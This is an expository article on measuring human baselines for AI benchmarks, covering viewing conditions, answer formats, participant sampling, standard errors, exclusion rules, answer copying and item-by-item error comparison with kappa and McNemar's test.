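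Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data, so a system could have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo found that Microsoft's system had an average error rate of 5.9% on these speakers and 7.5% on the four new ones. The human transcribers, who had not studied any of the voices, showed almost the same difference, with 6.0% and 7.7%. The new speakers were probably just harder to understand, although four people are too few to rule out some benefit from training on the familiar voices.

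Stolcke and Droppo expect that more transcribers, or transcribers who could discuss their disagreements, would lower the human error rate further, and they ask how much human effort to allow. In an earlier study of similar calls, careful transcribers disagreed with each other on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and quick ones on 9.6%. Researchers have since claimed more than parity. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) cites one paper with "Super-Human Performance" in its title and another that revisits the parity question.

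## Test conditions: time, instructions and display

Test conditions include what participants see or hear, for how long, and with what instructions, practice and tools. For example, IBM's transcribers could listen to a whole telephone conversation, while Microsoft's heard it in separate segments. Test conditions can greatly affect accuracy on images. In one experiment with pictures of rotated objects, people's accuracy rose from 70% to 99% when they could look for about two seconds instead of 40 milliseconds.

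### The same images under four viewing conditions

Kang and colleagues measured how much viewing conditions change human scores on existing benchmarks. They drew 96 items at random from each of ten sets of questions about images, 960 in all. The original questions had two to five possible answers. Kang and colleagues kept only the correct answer and one wrong answer picked at random, so a person who guessed every time would score 50%.

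Each image stayed on the screen either for 80 milliseconds, generally too short for the eyes to move to a second spot, or until the participant chose to continue. A patch of visual noise then replaced it. Participants read the question either only after the image had gone, or both before and after. Every item appeared in all four combinations of these conditions, but no participant saw the same item twice.

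In total, 153 people gave 35,136 answers. One hundred took the test online and 20 in person, each answering 240 items. Another 33 answered 192 items with the original answer options. (By coincidence, 153 people also started the main online test, but 53 of those are not in this total.) The online participants matched a box on the screen to a credit card, which let the software display images at a known physical size. Their accuracy was as follows:

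| Condition | Image on screen | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | after the image | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | before and after | 68.7% |
| Free viewing | as long as wanted | after the image | 75.8% |
| Guided search | as long as wanted | before and after | 81.0% |

The 14-point range understates the difference, because half of all guesses are correct. If a person knows the answer to a share s of the items and guesses on the rest, their accuracy is a = s + (1 − s)/2, so s = 2a − 1. By this formula, people knew the answer to 34% of the items after a glimpse and to 62% in guided search.

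When participants could look at an image for as long as they liked, they typically looked for two to three seconds. Reading the question before seeing the image raised their scores by 5.2 points when viewing time was unlimited, but by only 1.8 points when they had 80 milliseconds, which is barely distinguishable from no effect. Participants who read the question afterwards also had to remember the image, so their scores partly depended on memory.

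Guided search scored 24.4 points higher than the glimpse on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, but 6.7 points higher on SugarCrepe, where the task is to choose the better of two captions.

Kang and colleagues gave the same two-option items to 20 models. Thirteen scored higher than people who had only a glimpse, and six scored higher than people in guided search. The seven models that outscored the first group but not the second all scored between 68.9% and 75.9%. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5%, higher than people in every condition, while the seven weakest scored lower than people in every condition. Viewing conditions therefore determine whether a model outscores people mainly when the model is close to the human level, and these models are also the most likely to prompt claims of parity.

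### Two answers or five

The 33 people in the extra study answered items from the four benchmarks that had more than two options (four on average). They were 16 to 21 points less accurate than the people who saw the same items with two options.

Most of this fall comes from luck. If people know the answer to the same share s of items as before and guess among four options on the rest, their accuracy should be s + (1 − s)/4. The formula comes within three points of the measured accuracy in every condition:

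| Condition | Two options | Original options, predicted | Original options, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 59.2% | 39% | 41.1% |
| Cued glimpse | 62.3% | 43% | 41.5% |
| Free viewing | 67.2% | 51% | 51.0% |
| Guided search | 73.6% | 60% | 57.8% |

The people in the extra study probably understood the images about as well as the others did, then, and simply had fewer lucky guesses.

Some models lost much more. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, scored 81.7% on these items with two options, eight points above people in guided search. With the original options, it scored 51.3%, more than six points below them, although the formula predicts about 72%. A likely reason is that the model tends to choose particular wrong answers. When a random draw removes most of the wrong answers, it often removes the one the model would have chosen, and the model gets the item right by default. A two-option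 test can therefore favor a model over people even if both take the same test.

### Image size, zoom and published scores

Three of the ten benchmarks already had a published human score. On Winoground, where people match captions to images, the published score of 89.5% is close to the 87.5% that Kang and colleagues measured in guided search. On MMVP, which tests visual details that models often miss, the published score is 95.7%, while Kang and colleagues measured 82.5%. The largest gap is on V*, which asks about small details in large photographs. The published score is 98.95%, compared with 60.6% in guided search.

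Kang and colleagues call these comparisons approximate because the published scores cover each benchmark's full set of items in the original format, whereas their own scores cover 96 items with two options. They add that the original researchers only wanted to show that people could solve the tasks, and that failing to reproduce a score does not diminish that work.

However, the differences in format make the gaps harder to explain. The new V* score was lower, even though having fewer options should have raised it. MMVP's published score counts a pair of questions as correct only if both answers are right. If people get each question right 82.5% of the time and their errors are independent, they would get only about 68% of the pairs right.

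The display is a more likely explanation for V*. The images were at most 6.7 inches wide, viewed from about arm's length, and participants could not zoom in. After a glimpse, their accuracy on V* was 48%, no better than guessing. On one V* item, 13 of 14 models answered correctly, but no more than two of five people did in any condition. Kang and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to make out the small targets on a screen of fixed size.

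Enlarging the images from 2.5 to 6.7 inches raised accuracy by only 2.7 points across all benchmarks, from 71.7% to 74.4%. This small gain does not rule out the explanation, because the result would be the same if the smallest targets were still too small at 6.7 inches. Settling the question would require a test with zoom, which the study did not include.

People can do well with small targets in other tests. In *Front-to-Back* (2026), a benchmark in which people and models match front and rear views of the same vehicle, people were still 93.2% accurate on the smallest third of the rear views. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy fell to 38.7% on those views when it saw cropped images and did not reason at length before answering. A low human score on small details may therefore be due more to how the images were displayed than to the limits of human eyesight.

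A model that scores 90% on V* would be 29 points above people who cannot zoom but nine points below the published human score. Whether it beats people at finding small details therefore depends on whether they may enlarge the picture, as they would on any phone.

### How long people need to look

People take longer to recognize difficult images. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed 24 people computer-generated pictures of 51 objects, either upright or rotated into unusual poses. Participants chose between two names for each object. Half saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. Participants then repeated the test without a time limit.

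Short displays lowered people's accuracy only slightly when the objects were upright. It was 90.2% at 40 milliseconds and 98.0% both at 150 milliseconds and with no time limit. With rotated objects, it was 69.8% at 40 milliseconds, 88.4% at 150 and 98.9% with no limit. Five image-recognition networks averaged 67.1% on the rotated objects. People's lead over the networks therefore depended on display time, growing from about 3 points at 40 milliseconds to 32 with no limit.

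Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network had misread them, so the 32-point human lead is probably an overestimate. On the other rotated pictures, the best of the five networks scored 82%, while people were nearly perfect. Participants had also glimpsed the pictures before the untimed test, though Ollikka and colleagues expect this made little difference. Even without a time limit, people did not lead every model. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which handles both images and text, scored 97.7%.

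Giving people more time does not always change whether they outperform models. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested counting with pictures of animals, some of them altered so that the usual count was wrong. People's accuracy rose from 72% when they saw a picture for 0.2 seconds to 97% with two seconds. At 0.2 seconds, about a third of their answers matched the animal's usual count, but they were still right on 50% of the altered pictures, while the models averaged about 2%.

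Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, graded the difficulty of images by *minimum viewing time*, the shortest display after which most people can recognise the object. They used 4,771 photographs of household objects from ImageNet and ObjectNet, a collection of pictures people took in their own homes, and cropped each one around the object. Online participants saw a photograph for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds, followed by visual noise, and then picked one of 50 names. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration, which gave about 200,000 answers.

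ImageNet and ObjectNet both consisted mostly of easy images. Mayo and colleagues estimate that slightly under 90% of a model's score on them comes from images that people recognise easily. ObjectNet's designers set out to make a more varied and less biased test, but its mix of easy and hard images was almost the same as ImageNet's. Mayo and colleagues warn that the usual way of checking labels, a quick vote among several people, tends to remove hard images.

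An easy test set hides the effect of viewing conditions. Suppose 90 of 100 images are easy, and people get 99% of those right however briefly they look. On the other ten images, they score 60% after a short look and 95% after a long one. Their overall accuracy is 95.1% with short looks and 98.6% with long ones. The 35-point difference on the hard images becomes a 3.5-point difference overall, and a reader might conclude that viewing time hardly matters.

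Minimum viewing time is a rough measure for any single image. If 60% of people can recognise an object after 50 milliseconds, there is a 29% chance that fewer than four of seven people will do so, which would make the image look harder than it is. These errors matter less for the overall mix of easy and hard images. The measure also omits the difficulty of finding an object in a cluttered scene, because the researchers cropped out the clutter. But it does not depend on any particular model, and Mayo and colleagues estimate that grading a dataset costs a few hundred dollars.

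In *Front-to-Back*, people viewing the full images spent a median of 7.8 seconds on pairs they got right and 20.0 seconds on pairs they got wrong, probably because the latter were harder. A ten-second limit would have interrupted more than half of the wrong answers and fewer than half of the right ones, so it would have lowered accuracy less than one would expect from the number of interruptions.

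### Pay, supervision, practice and feedback

Mayo and colleagues repeated their test in a laboratory with 12 people and 200 of the photographs. With ten seconds to look, these participants were almost 100% accurate, about ten points better than the online participants. Kang and colleagues' participants gained about nine points from unlimited viewing time if they read the question only after seeing the image, and about 12 if they also read it before.

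The laboratory participants earned $20 for just under an hour, while online participants earned over $10 an hour. An experimenter also stayed in the laboratory to keep participants from being distracted. The laboratory screens were faster, but a few milliseconds can't matter when a display lasts ten seconds. Mayo and colleagues think the online participants were more distracted. That is plausible, but the comparison can't separate the effects of supervision and pay.

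At 17 milliseconds the result reversed, and the laboratory participants were half as accurate as the online ones. Many home monitors are slow and keep an image visible for about twice as long as intended. An online test can therefore underestimate people's accuracy when they have plenty of time and overestimate it when they have very little.

None of these experiments compared practised people with beginners. The best evidence on practice is still the ImageNet test, where the annotator with more practice had less than half the other's error rate, though the two may also have differed in ability.

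Practice gets people used to the buttons and the pace. If they also see the correct answers, they learn which answers are scored as correct, much as a model does from its training labels. Nangia and Bowman's workers saw only 20 such answers for each language task, far fewer than BERT did.

*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) points out that adults bring a lifetime of visual experience to any test. Giving people and models the same number of examples therefore would not make them equal in vision, just as it would not in reading. Researchers can't equalise that history, so they can only report how much practice and feedback each side had with the task itself.

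### Equal limits or normal working conditions

Researchers disagree about what makes a comparison fair. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should account for the different limits of people and machines before drawing conclusions from a difference in behaviour. Firestone borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they manage to do with that knowledge in a particular situation.

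English speakers struggle with a sentence like "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked". They know all the grammar in it, but they run out of working memory. If a test presented such sentences only once, a program with more memory could outscore people without knowing any more grammar. A test that let people reread the sentence or work it out on paper would measure their grammar better, but it would be a worse measure of how well they follow speech.

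Comparing people and machines sometimes requires giving the machine human limits. Researchers can alter a picture of a cat so slightly that people see no change, yet a network labels it a dog. Firestone describes an experiment in which researchers designed the alterations to fool networks that received the picture through a simulated human retina. The resulting pictures also looked like dogs to people who saw them briefly. Part of the original difference between people and networks came from the eye's inability to detect such fine changes, not from how people interpret what they see.

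Researchers can also give people the same limits as a machine. Some networks label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", which makes more sense given that they must choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a choice of labels from the same list, the people agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

In other cases, a fair test requires different images for people and machines. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues cropped and blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last of these small reductions cut people's accuracy by 71 percentage points, but that of computer programs by only 14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people rely on features that the programs lacked.

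However, they had searched for the crops at which people start to fail, so a steep drop for people was to be expected. Funke and colleagues ran a similar search with a network in place of the people. On the crops at which the network started to fail, its probability of giving the right answer fell by 99 points. The steep drop was therefore no longer evidence that human vision works in a special way, although the network failed on different crops and so still needed different details than people did.

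A gap between people and models can remain even under equal limits. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine local cues into a whole. Three models completed the same 60-item form as people, with the same questions and scoring. People averaged 66.67%, and none of the models averaged more than 30%. Differences in questions or scoring can't explain this gap.

A difference that remains in a fair comparison still applies only to the models tested. Firestone's example was judging whether two shapes are the same, which is trivial for people but which nine networks could hardly do. Funke and colleagues trained a larger network of a similar type on 28,000 images, and it did well.

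Funke and colleagues note that viewing time has no equivalent in a network without memory of earlier steps. Showing people an image for 80 milliseconds may therefore restrict them far more than it would restrict any model. Researchers can restrict a model's view in other ways, for example by reducing the detail it receives. When Kang and colleagues did this to Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 76.1%. In guided search, the model did better than people when it had full detail but worse when it had the least.

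The opposing view is that people should work as they normally do, because a score under artificial limits describes a situation that hardly ever occurs. Ollikka and colleagues raise this kind of objection to a 2021 study that gave people 200 milliseconds to look at each distorted image and found that networks were closing the gap with them. Their own results with rotated objects show that a time limit can remove most of a human lead. However, they did not repeat the 2021 study without a limit, and extra time might have helped less there because the distortions were mostly blur and changes of colour or texture.

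People's normal work falls short of their best, though. Stolcke and Droppo defended Microsoft's speech test by arguing that it measured transcribers doing their ordinary job, mistakes included. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns of a bias in which critics judge machines against an inflated idea of human competence. A researcher would make this mistake by testing rested, well-paid specialists with unlimited time and calling the result normal human performance.

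Much of the disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) distinguishes comparisons that test whether a machine has reached human-level accuracy from those that test whether it shares aspects of human perception. Artificial limits are useful for questions about perception. For example, a researcher who wants to know what people extract from an image before they can move their eyes has to remove the image before then.

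A post office that is considering replacing its sorters with a program should let them turn the envelope, check the postcode against the name of the town and work at their usual pace, and it should give the program the whole envelope too. Its result would be weak evidence of whether people or programs are better at recognising a single digit. To find that out, a researcher would have to show both only the digit and allow both the same answers. A researcher who wants to show that people can solve a task at all should give them as much time, practice and magnification as they want, but should not present their score as typical.

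Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard condition for questions about images because it most closely resembles how models usually receive an image and a question, and because people agreed with each other most often in that condition. All participants gave the same answer to 45% of the items under guided search, compared with 22% after a glimpse. The items, answer options and scoring should be the same for people and models. If small details matter, people should be able to zoom in or see the image at full resolution. If they can't, the researchers should label the human score as limited by the display.

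They also ask researchers to report how long people saw each image and when they read the question, along with the image's size and resolution, the viewing distance, the response format, the number of people per item and how much those people agreed. The list leaves out practice, feedback and pay. Researchers should also report pay and supervision, given the ten-point difference between Mayo and colleagues' online and laboratory participants.

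## Which people, and how many

Two teams can use the same items, answer key and test conditions and still report different human scores, because they test different people or combine the answers differently. "Human accuracy" can mean the accuracy of an average participant, a trained one, an expert, the best person in a group or a majority vote. This choice can determine whether people or the model score higher. On ImageNet, for example, GoogLeNet's error rate fell between those of two human annotators, with the more practiced annotator doing better than the network.

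### Average people and the best of them

Participants collectively solved every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, but a single person might solve only half. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post, examines the 120 puzzles used to score AI systems on the leaderboard. On average, nine or ten people tried each puzzle and about 4.8 solved it, so the post puts average human performance at 53% or lower. The averages of 66% and 75% that Chollet and colleagues reported were counted differently. The post's author knows of nobody who has solved all 120 puzzles and doubts that anyone could. A model that solved 70% of them would score well above the average participant but 30 percentage points below the group's combined score.

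Which of these people should stand for "human" depends on the claim. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 required that people with no prior training could solve every environment. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that they therefore tested members of the general population. A hospital that wants to know whether a program reads X-rays as well as its radiologists do has to test radiologists, preferably ordinary ones.

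The best person's score is partly luck, so it tends to overstate that person's accuracy. Suppose ten equally able people, each with a true accuracy of 90%, answer 100 items. By chance alone, the highest of their ten scores will be about 94%. IBM's team introduced this bias on a small scale when it picked its best transcriber by the scores on the test itself. Choosing the person on one half of the items and reporting their score on the other half would avoid the problem.

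### What a majority vote adds

If three people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right whenever all three or exactly two of them are right:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, although nobody has become any better at the task.

People often miss the same items, so their mistakes are not independent. One AT&T reader missed at least half of the envelope digits that the other missed, and the two ImageNet annotators shared five misses, when about one would be expected by chance. Suppose everyone gets the same five items in every 100 wrong and errs independently on the other 95. If each person is right 90% of the time overall, a majority vote of three people is right only 94.2% of the time. If people made all their mistakes on the same items, voting would not improve accuracy.

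Majority voting lowers agreement with the answer key on items where most people would choose a different answer. Suppose the key says 9 for the digit with the half-closed loop, but 70% of readers would call it a 4. One reader matches the key 30% of the time. A majority of three matches it with probability 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or 21.6%. Voting amplifies whatever most people think, including their shared misreadings and any disagreements with the key.

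Comparing a panel of five people with a single answer from a model is also unfair, since the researcher could let the model answer five times and take its most common answer. If the model's score comes from one attempt, or is averaged over several, the comparable human figure is the average individual score. A panel's score is still useful to someone who would use a panel in practice, such as a team that buys labels from several workers and combines them.

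### Sampling people and sampling items

A human score is uncertain because other people would have scored differently and because other items would have been easier or harder. When P people all answer the same N items, the standard error of their mean score, which is its typical distance from the long-run value, is approximately

SE ≈ √(s_P²/P + s_N²/N)

Here s_P is the standard deviation of people's scores, and s_N is the standard deviation, across items, of the share of people who got each item right. The formula slightly overstates the error because some of the random noise in individual answers enters both terms. Testing more people does not reduce the error that comes from the chance selection of items, nor does adding items remove differences in ability between people.

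For example, the four students Chaaban and Scheessele tested on the envelope digits had error rates of 2.15%, 2.15%, 2.15% and 3.05%, excluding the four mislabelled images. The mean is 2.375% and the standard deviation is 0.45 points, so the first term gives a standard error of 0.45/√4, or 0.225 points. Because four people give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, a 95% interval has to extend 3.18 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 1.96, from about 1.7% to 3.1%.

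That interval accounts only for variation among people, and it assumes that error rates in the population roughly follow a bell curve. Four numbers, three of them identical, can't confirm that assumption. The interval also applies only to people like these paid undergraduates, and professional mail sorters could fall outside it.

The published totals don't show which digits each student missed, so they give only a range for the second term, which covers the choice of digits. If no two students missed the same digit, that term alone would give a standard error of 0.16 points. If three students missed the same 43 digits and the fourth missed those and 18 more, it would give 0.33. The total standard error is therefore between 0.28 and 0.40 points, and the choice of digits contributes about as much error as the choice of students. A researcher can leave out the second term when measuring how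 people do on these 2,003 digits, but not when estimating how well people read envelopes in general.

### Nine people and a narrow lead

SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning with trick questions and questions about space, time and social situations. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, it has 213 questions with six options each, and the nine people behind its human baseline answered only some of them. They averaged 83.7%, which Epoch AI calls provisional. An earlier version of the site, called Simple Bench, said that English speakers "can score 90%+". Both statements could be true, since some people can beat the average, but a model would have to score over six points higher to reach 90% than to match the baseline.

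SimpleBench's owners used to state on its site that people outperformed every model tested, including the best, Claude Fable, which scored 81.9%. They have since struck out that claim and the words "Still Surpasses" in the subtitle. Tabbit, a website that labels its own figures as unverified, listed a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, at 86% or higher in September 2026. That same month, researchers who had built a visual benchmark consulted SimpleBench and cited it as evidence that leading models lag significantly behind people.

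The data could not support a claim in either direction. Tabbit describes the nine as native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, each of whom answered 25 random questions, for a total of 225 answers. Those details may be slightly off, because no whole number of correct answers out of 225 gives the reported 83.7%. With about that many answers, the long-run score of such people could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 88%, even if all nine were equally able. Both models' scores fall in that range if Fable 5.1's was not far above 86%. The site announced a lead over Claude Fable of 1.8 points, or about four answers.

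If people differ in ability, the range is wider. Suppose the standard deviation of true accuracy is eight points, which is not much for trick questions. Chance adds about 7.4 points of spread to each person's score on 25 questions, and the 95% interval for the mean of nine people grows to roughly 75% to 92%. If each person answered all 213 questions, chance would add little spread, but the interval would still run from about 77% to 90%. The team would have to test more people to narrow it further.

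### Twenty annotators and a wide lead

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a visual benchmark from the companies Scale AI and Elorian, has 522 tasks about images and video clips that don't show the answer directly, so a viewer must infer it. One task asks whether the letter T of a "WAL-MART" sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. Answers are free text and count as correct only if they meet every criterion on a list. The paper reports 93.1% for twenty annotators and 53.6% for the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra. On a later leaderboard from Scale Labs, Gemini 4 Argon leads the models with 55.4%.

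The annotators also noted how confident they were. They got 94.1% right on the 459 tasks where they were sure and 85.7% right on the 63 where they were unsure. These counts add up to 522, so each task apparently received one human answer, with an average of 26 answers per annotator. This design covers many tasks, but it rules out voting and measuring agreement between annotators. It also makes annotators hard to compare, because one with a low score may have been given harder tasks.

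Guo and colleagues report an interval for every model's score but not for the human score. With 522 answers, the human score could plausibly be between 91% and 95%. If the annotators' true accuracies have a standard deviation of five points, the interval widens to about three points on each side. Either way, people lead the best model by more than 30 points. Twenty people are enough to confirm a gap that large, though nine were too few to confirm a two-point gap on SimpleBench.

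A larger sample would not show which people the twenty represent. Guo and colleagues designed the tasks for "any attentive adult" but recruited the annotators through a professional data-annotation provider. Professional annotators are used to reading instructions closely and writing what an examiner wants to see. The paper does not state whether any of the twenty had also written or reviewed tasks.

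The selection of tasks probably raised the human score too. Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and reviewers kept only the 522 that they approved unanimously in three successive rounds. They mostly dropped tasks that had no answer everyone agreed on or whose answer was plainly visible in the picture. People would presumably have scored lower on the first kind, and models might have scored higher on the second. Removing these tasks serves the benchmark's purpose, but it would also widen the gap between people and models. It is unlikely to explain most of that gap, since even the best model fails nearly half of the remaining tasks.

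People scored 97.0% on questions about time and causes and 89.1% on social questions. For tasks about what someone in the picture thinks or feels, Guo and colleagues warn that agreement within a "demographically narrow annotator pool" does not make an inference universal, and they treat scores on these tasks as agreement with the annotators' judgement. A viewer from elsewhere who reads a gesture differently would count as wrong.

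### Baselines from one person

Some baselines come from a single participant. One score has no spread, so the first term of the standard error cannot be calculated.

MNIST-1D replaces each handwritten digit with a wavy line of 40 points. Its makers start from a hand-drawn template for each digit, shift it, add noise and smooth the result. Nobody reads such lines in daily life, so the one person who served as the baseline studied the training set before scoring 96% on the test set. A convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, scored 94%. In *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset*, Beebe, Uzor and colleagues (2026) call the 96% an "upper bound" for models and describe their own best networks as near-human. That description depends on one person's score, and it would have changed if a second person had scored 92% or 99%, as might have happened.

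Overhead-MNIST consists of small grey satellite pictures of ten kinds of object, such as ships, stadiums and parking lots. In *Overhead MNIST*, Noever and Miller Noever (2021) had one volunteer classify 1,042 of them. The volunteer got 978 right, or 93.9%, which the abstract calls "peak human performance". A small network scored about 96.4%. The researchers had first recruited the volunteer, who was trained in design and fashion, for a test with pictures of clothes.

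Parking lots account for 26 of the volunteer's 64 mistakes. If the volunteer had recognised all of them, the human score would have matched the network's 96.4%. The network's lead might well have disappeared if the volunteer had first spent a morning looking at aerial images of parking lots, or if a different volunteer had taken the test.

The clothes came from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures from an online shop. Crowd workers without fashion expertise had scored 83.5% on 1,000 of its test images. The volunteer classified 1,270 images twice and scored 85.0% and 85.1%. Expertise therefore made little difference, if any, since the crowd's score is uncertain by more than two points on each side and the volunteer's results cover only nine of the ten categories. The two runs look almost identical until one separates the kinds of clothing:

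| Category | Images | Correct, first run | Correct, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt | 226 | 169 | 217 |
| Shirt | 137 | 79 | 46 |
| Pullover | 64 | 63 | 55 |
| Coat | 129 | 66 | 67 |
| All nine categories | 1,270 | 1,079 | 1,081 |

The volunteer probably called more of the doubtful garments T-shirts the second time, and so got 48 more T-shirts right and 33 more shirts wrong. A reader would conclude from the first run alone that people recognise only 75% of T-shirts, and from the second alone that they recognise almost all of them. The total score was stable, but both runs came from the same person, so it isn't evidence about other people either.

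Researchers sometimes serve as their own baseline. Setterqvist and colleagues practised on the EMNIST digits for a few days and found that their error rate still seemed to be above 1.5%, more than three times that of their program. They knew the dataset and had good reason to learn it, so lack of practice doesn't obviously explain the gap. But they give no exact figure, and they were not neutral participants because they had built the program. The comparison would be more convincing if outsiders had taken the same test.

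### Removing careless participants

Excluding people who fail attention checks removes careless answers, some of which are errors. Peterson and colleagues excluded 14 of roughly 2,600 people from CIFAR-10H for failing these checks. If those 14 had clicked at random among the ten categories while everyone else was right 95% of the time, keeping them would have lowered average accuracy by about half a percentage point. That difference hardly matters on blurry photographs, but it is more than twice the human error rate quoted for MNIST.

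Excluding people for low scores on the test itself raises the baseline even when nobody was careless. Suppose the same ten equally able people each answer 100 items with a true accuracy of 90%. If the researcher drops the two lowest scorers, the other eight will average about 91%, and the extra point is due only to luck. With 25 items per person, the number Tabbit describes for SimpleBench, the same rule would add about two points.

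A qualifying round on separate items avoids this bias, but it changes the reference group. SuperGLUE let only workers with at least the median practice score continue, so for most of its tasks "human" means the better half of the workers who tried. Nangia and Bowman admitted anyone who scored at least 65%, so their "human" is closer to an ordinary worker who has read the instructions. Either rule is acceptable as long as readers know which one produced the score.

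When a post office compares a program with its sorters, the sorters' ordinary mistakes are part of what it wants to measure, and even a fair attention check could remove some of them. The best protection against excluding people to get a convenient result is to set the exclusion rule before anyone takes the test, base it on items that don't count towards the score, and publish the result with and without the excluded participants.

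### Answers copied from a model

Attention checks do little against a participant who pastes the questions into a chatbot, since the chatbot will usually pass them too. If a share q of the answers comes from a model with accuracy a, and people's own accuracy is h, the measured human score is

(1 − q)h + qa

If people copy answers from a model, the measured human baseline can be too high or too low. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people scored 90.8% on their own questions, and the best models were right on about 97% of single attempts. If a fifth of the human answers had come from such a model, people without help would have scored only about 89%. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, copying would make people look worse. On SimpleBench, the best models and people score about the same, so the baseline would barely move even if half of the answers were copied, and nobody could detect the copying from the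 score.

A large human lead limits how much copying can have happened. Guo and colleagues do not report a check for copying, but their results allow a rough one. Suppose every answer that people wrote themselves was correct, and copied answers were right as often as GPT-6 Astra's, 53.6% of the time. A human score of 93.1% would then mean that about 15% of the answers were copied. Since people surely made some mistakes, the true share must be lower, unless the annotators had access to a much better model or copied mainly on tasks that models find easy.

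Copying also makes majority votes less reliable. Three workers who ask the same chatbot will tend to give the same wrong answer, which will look like agreement among people.

Asking participants not to use AI works only with those who comply, but a test can also be designed to make AI harder to use. Kang and colleagues showed an image for only 80 milliseconds, so participants had no time to copy it, though this method wouldn't work for a page of text. Researchers can also check for AI use by having a small group answer some of the same items under supervision. If the online participants do much better than that group on the items that models usually answer correctly, and no better on the rest, some of them probably used AI.

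## Comparing errors item by item

Two respondents with the same accuracy can fail on completely different items. Suppose a mail sorter and a program each misread ten of the same 100 digits, so both score 90%. A sorter who checks the program's answers will catch none of its mistakes if both misread the same ten digits, but could catch all ten if they have no misread digits in common.

Golan and colleagues give an example of how equal scores can come from different methods. Owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could learn to tell pets from wild animals by the traces each kind of camera leaves in the picture. It might score as well as people on such photographs, but it would probably fail on a wild fox photographed with a phone.

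### Agreement beyond chance

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed error consistency, a measure of overlapping failures. It uses only whether each respondent got an item right or wrong. Two respondents agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

Accurate respondents agree on most items by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

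p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

For the sorter and the program, this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most there could be. The formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure agreement between raters:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement. If the sorter and the program agree on 90 of the 100 digits, κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. In that case, they both misread the same five digits, where chance predicts one, and each misreads five more that the other reads correctly. κ would be 1 if they misread the same ten digits, and about −0.11 if they had no misread digits in common.

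*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to interpret kappa when both accuracies are equal. We would expect a kappa of 0.44 if the program copied the sorter's result, right or wrong, on 44% of the digits and was right or wrong independently on the rest.

Kappa is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. Suppose the sorter still misreads ten digits but the program misreads only two of those ten. Kappa is then only 0.31, even though the sorter makes both of the program's mistakes. If the program made no mistakes, kappa would be 0 whatever the sorter did. A very accurate model therefore can't have a high kappa with people who make more mistakes.

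Kappa is also imprecise in small experiments. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, and wider for respondents who were nearly always right. They recommend using at least 1,000 items, hard enough to keep accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%.

Ordinary MNIST digits are much too easy for comparing errors item by item. If a person and a network each misread 20 of the 10,000 test images, the expected number of shared misreadings by chance is 0.04. Each image they both misread adds about 0.05 to kappa, so a few illegible digits would determine the result.

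### Testing for a difference on the same items

If two respondents answered the same items, a researcher can compare their accuracy with McNemar's test. This paired test is better than comparing the two scores as if they came from separate samples. It uses only the items that exactly one respondent got wrong.

In an invented case, a network misreads 23 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, as many as the 2012 network described earlier, and a person misreads 20. Eight images are on both lists. The model alone therefore misses 15 and the person alone misses 12. The eight shared misses and the 9,965 images that both read correctly do not favour either side. The test statistic is the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum:

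z = (15 − 12) / √(15 + 12) ≈ 0.58

A value above 1.96 or below -1.96 is usually taken as evidence of a difference. If the two were equally accurate, each of the 27 images would be equally likely to fall on either side. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would then occur more than half the time, so this result is no evidence of a difference. It doesn't show that the two are equally accurate either, because 27 images are too few to detect a small difference.

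Kappa here is 0.37, so the person and the network share far more misses than chance predicts, even though the paired test finds no difference in accuracy. A gap of three images would be unconvincing whatever the overlap. Even if the network had missed the 20 images the person missed and three more, the two would differ on only three images, and three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

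The test treats the person as fixed, so its result applies only to this particular reader.

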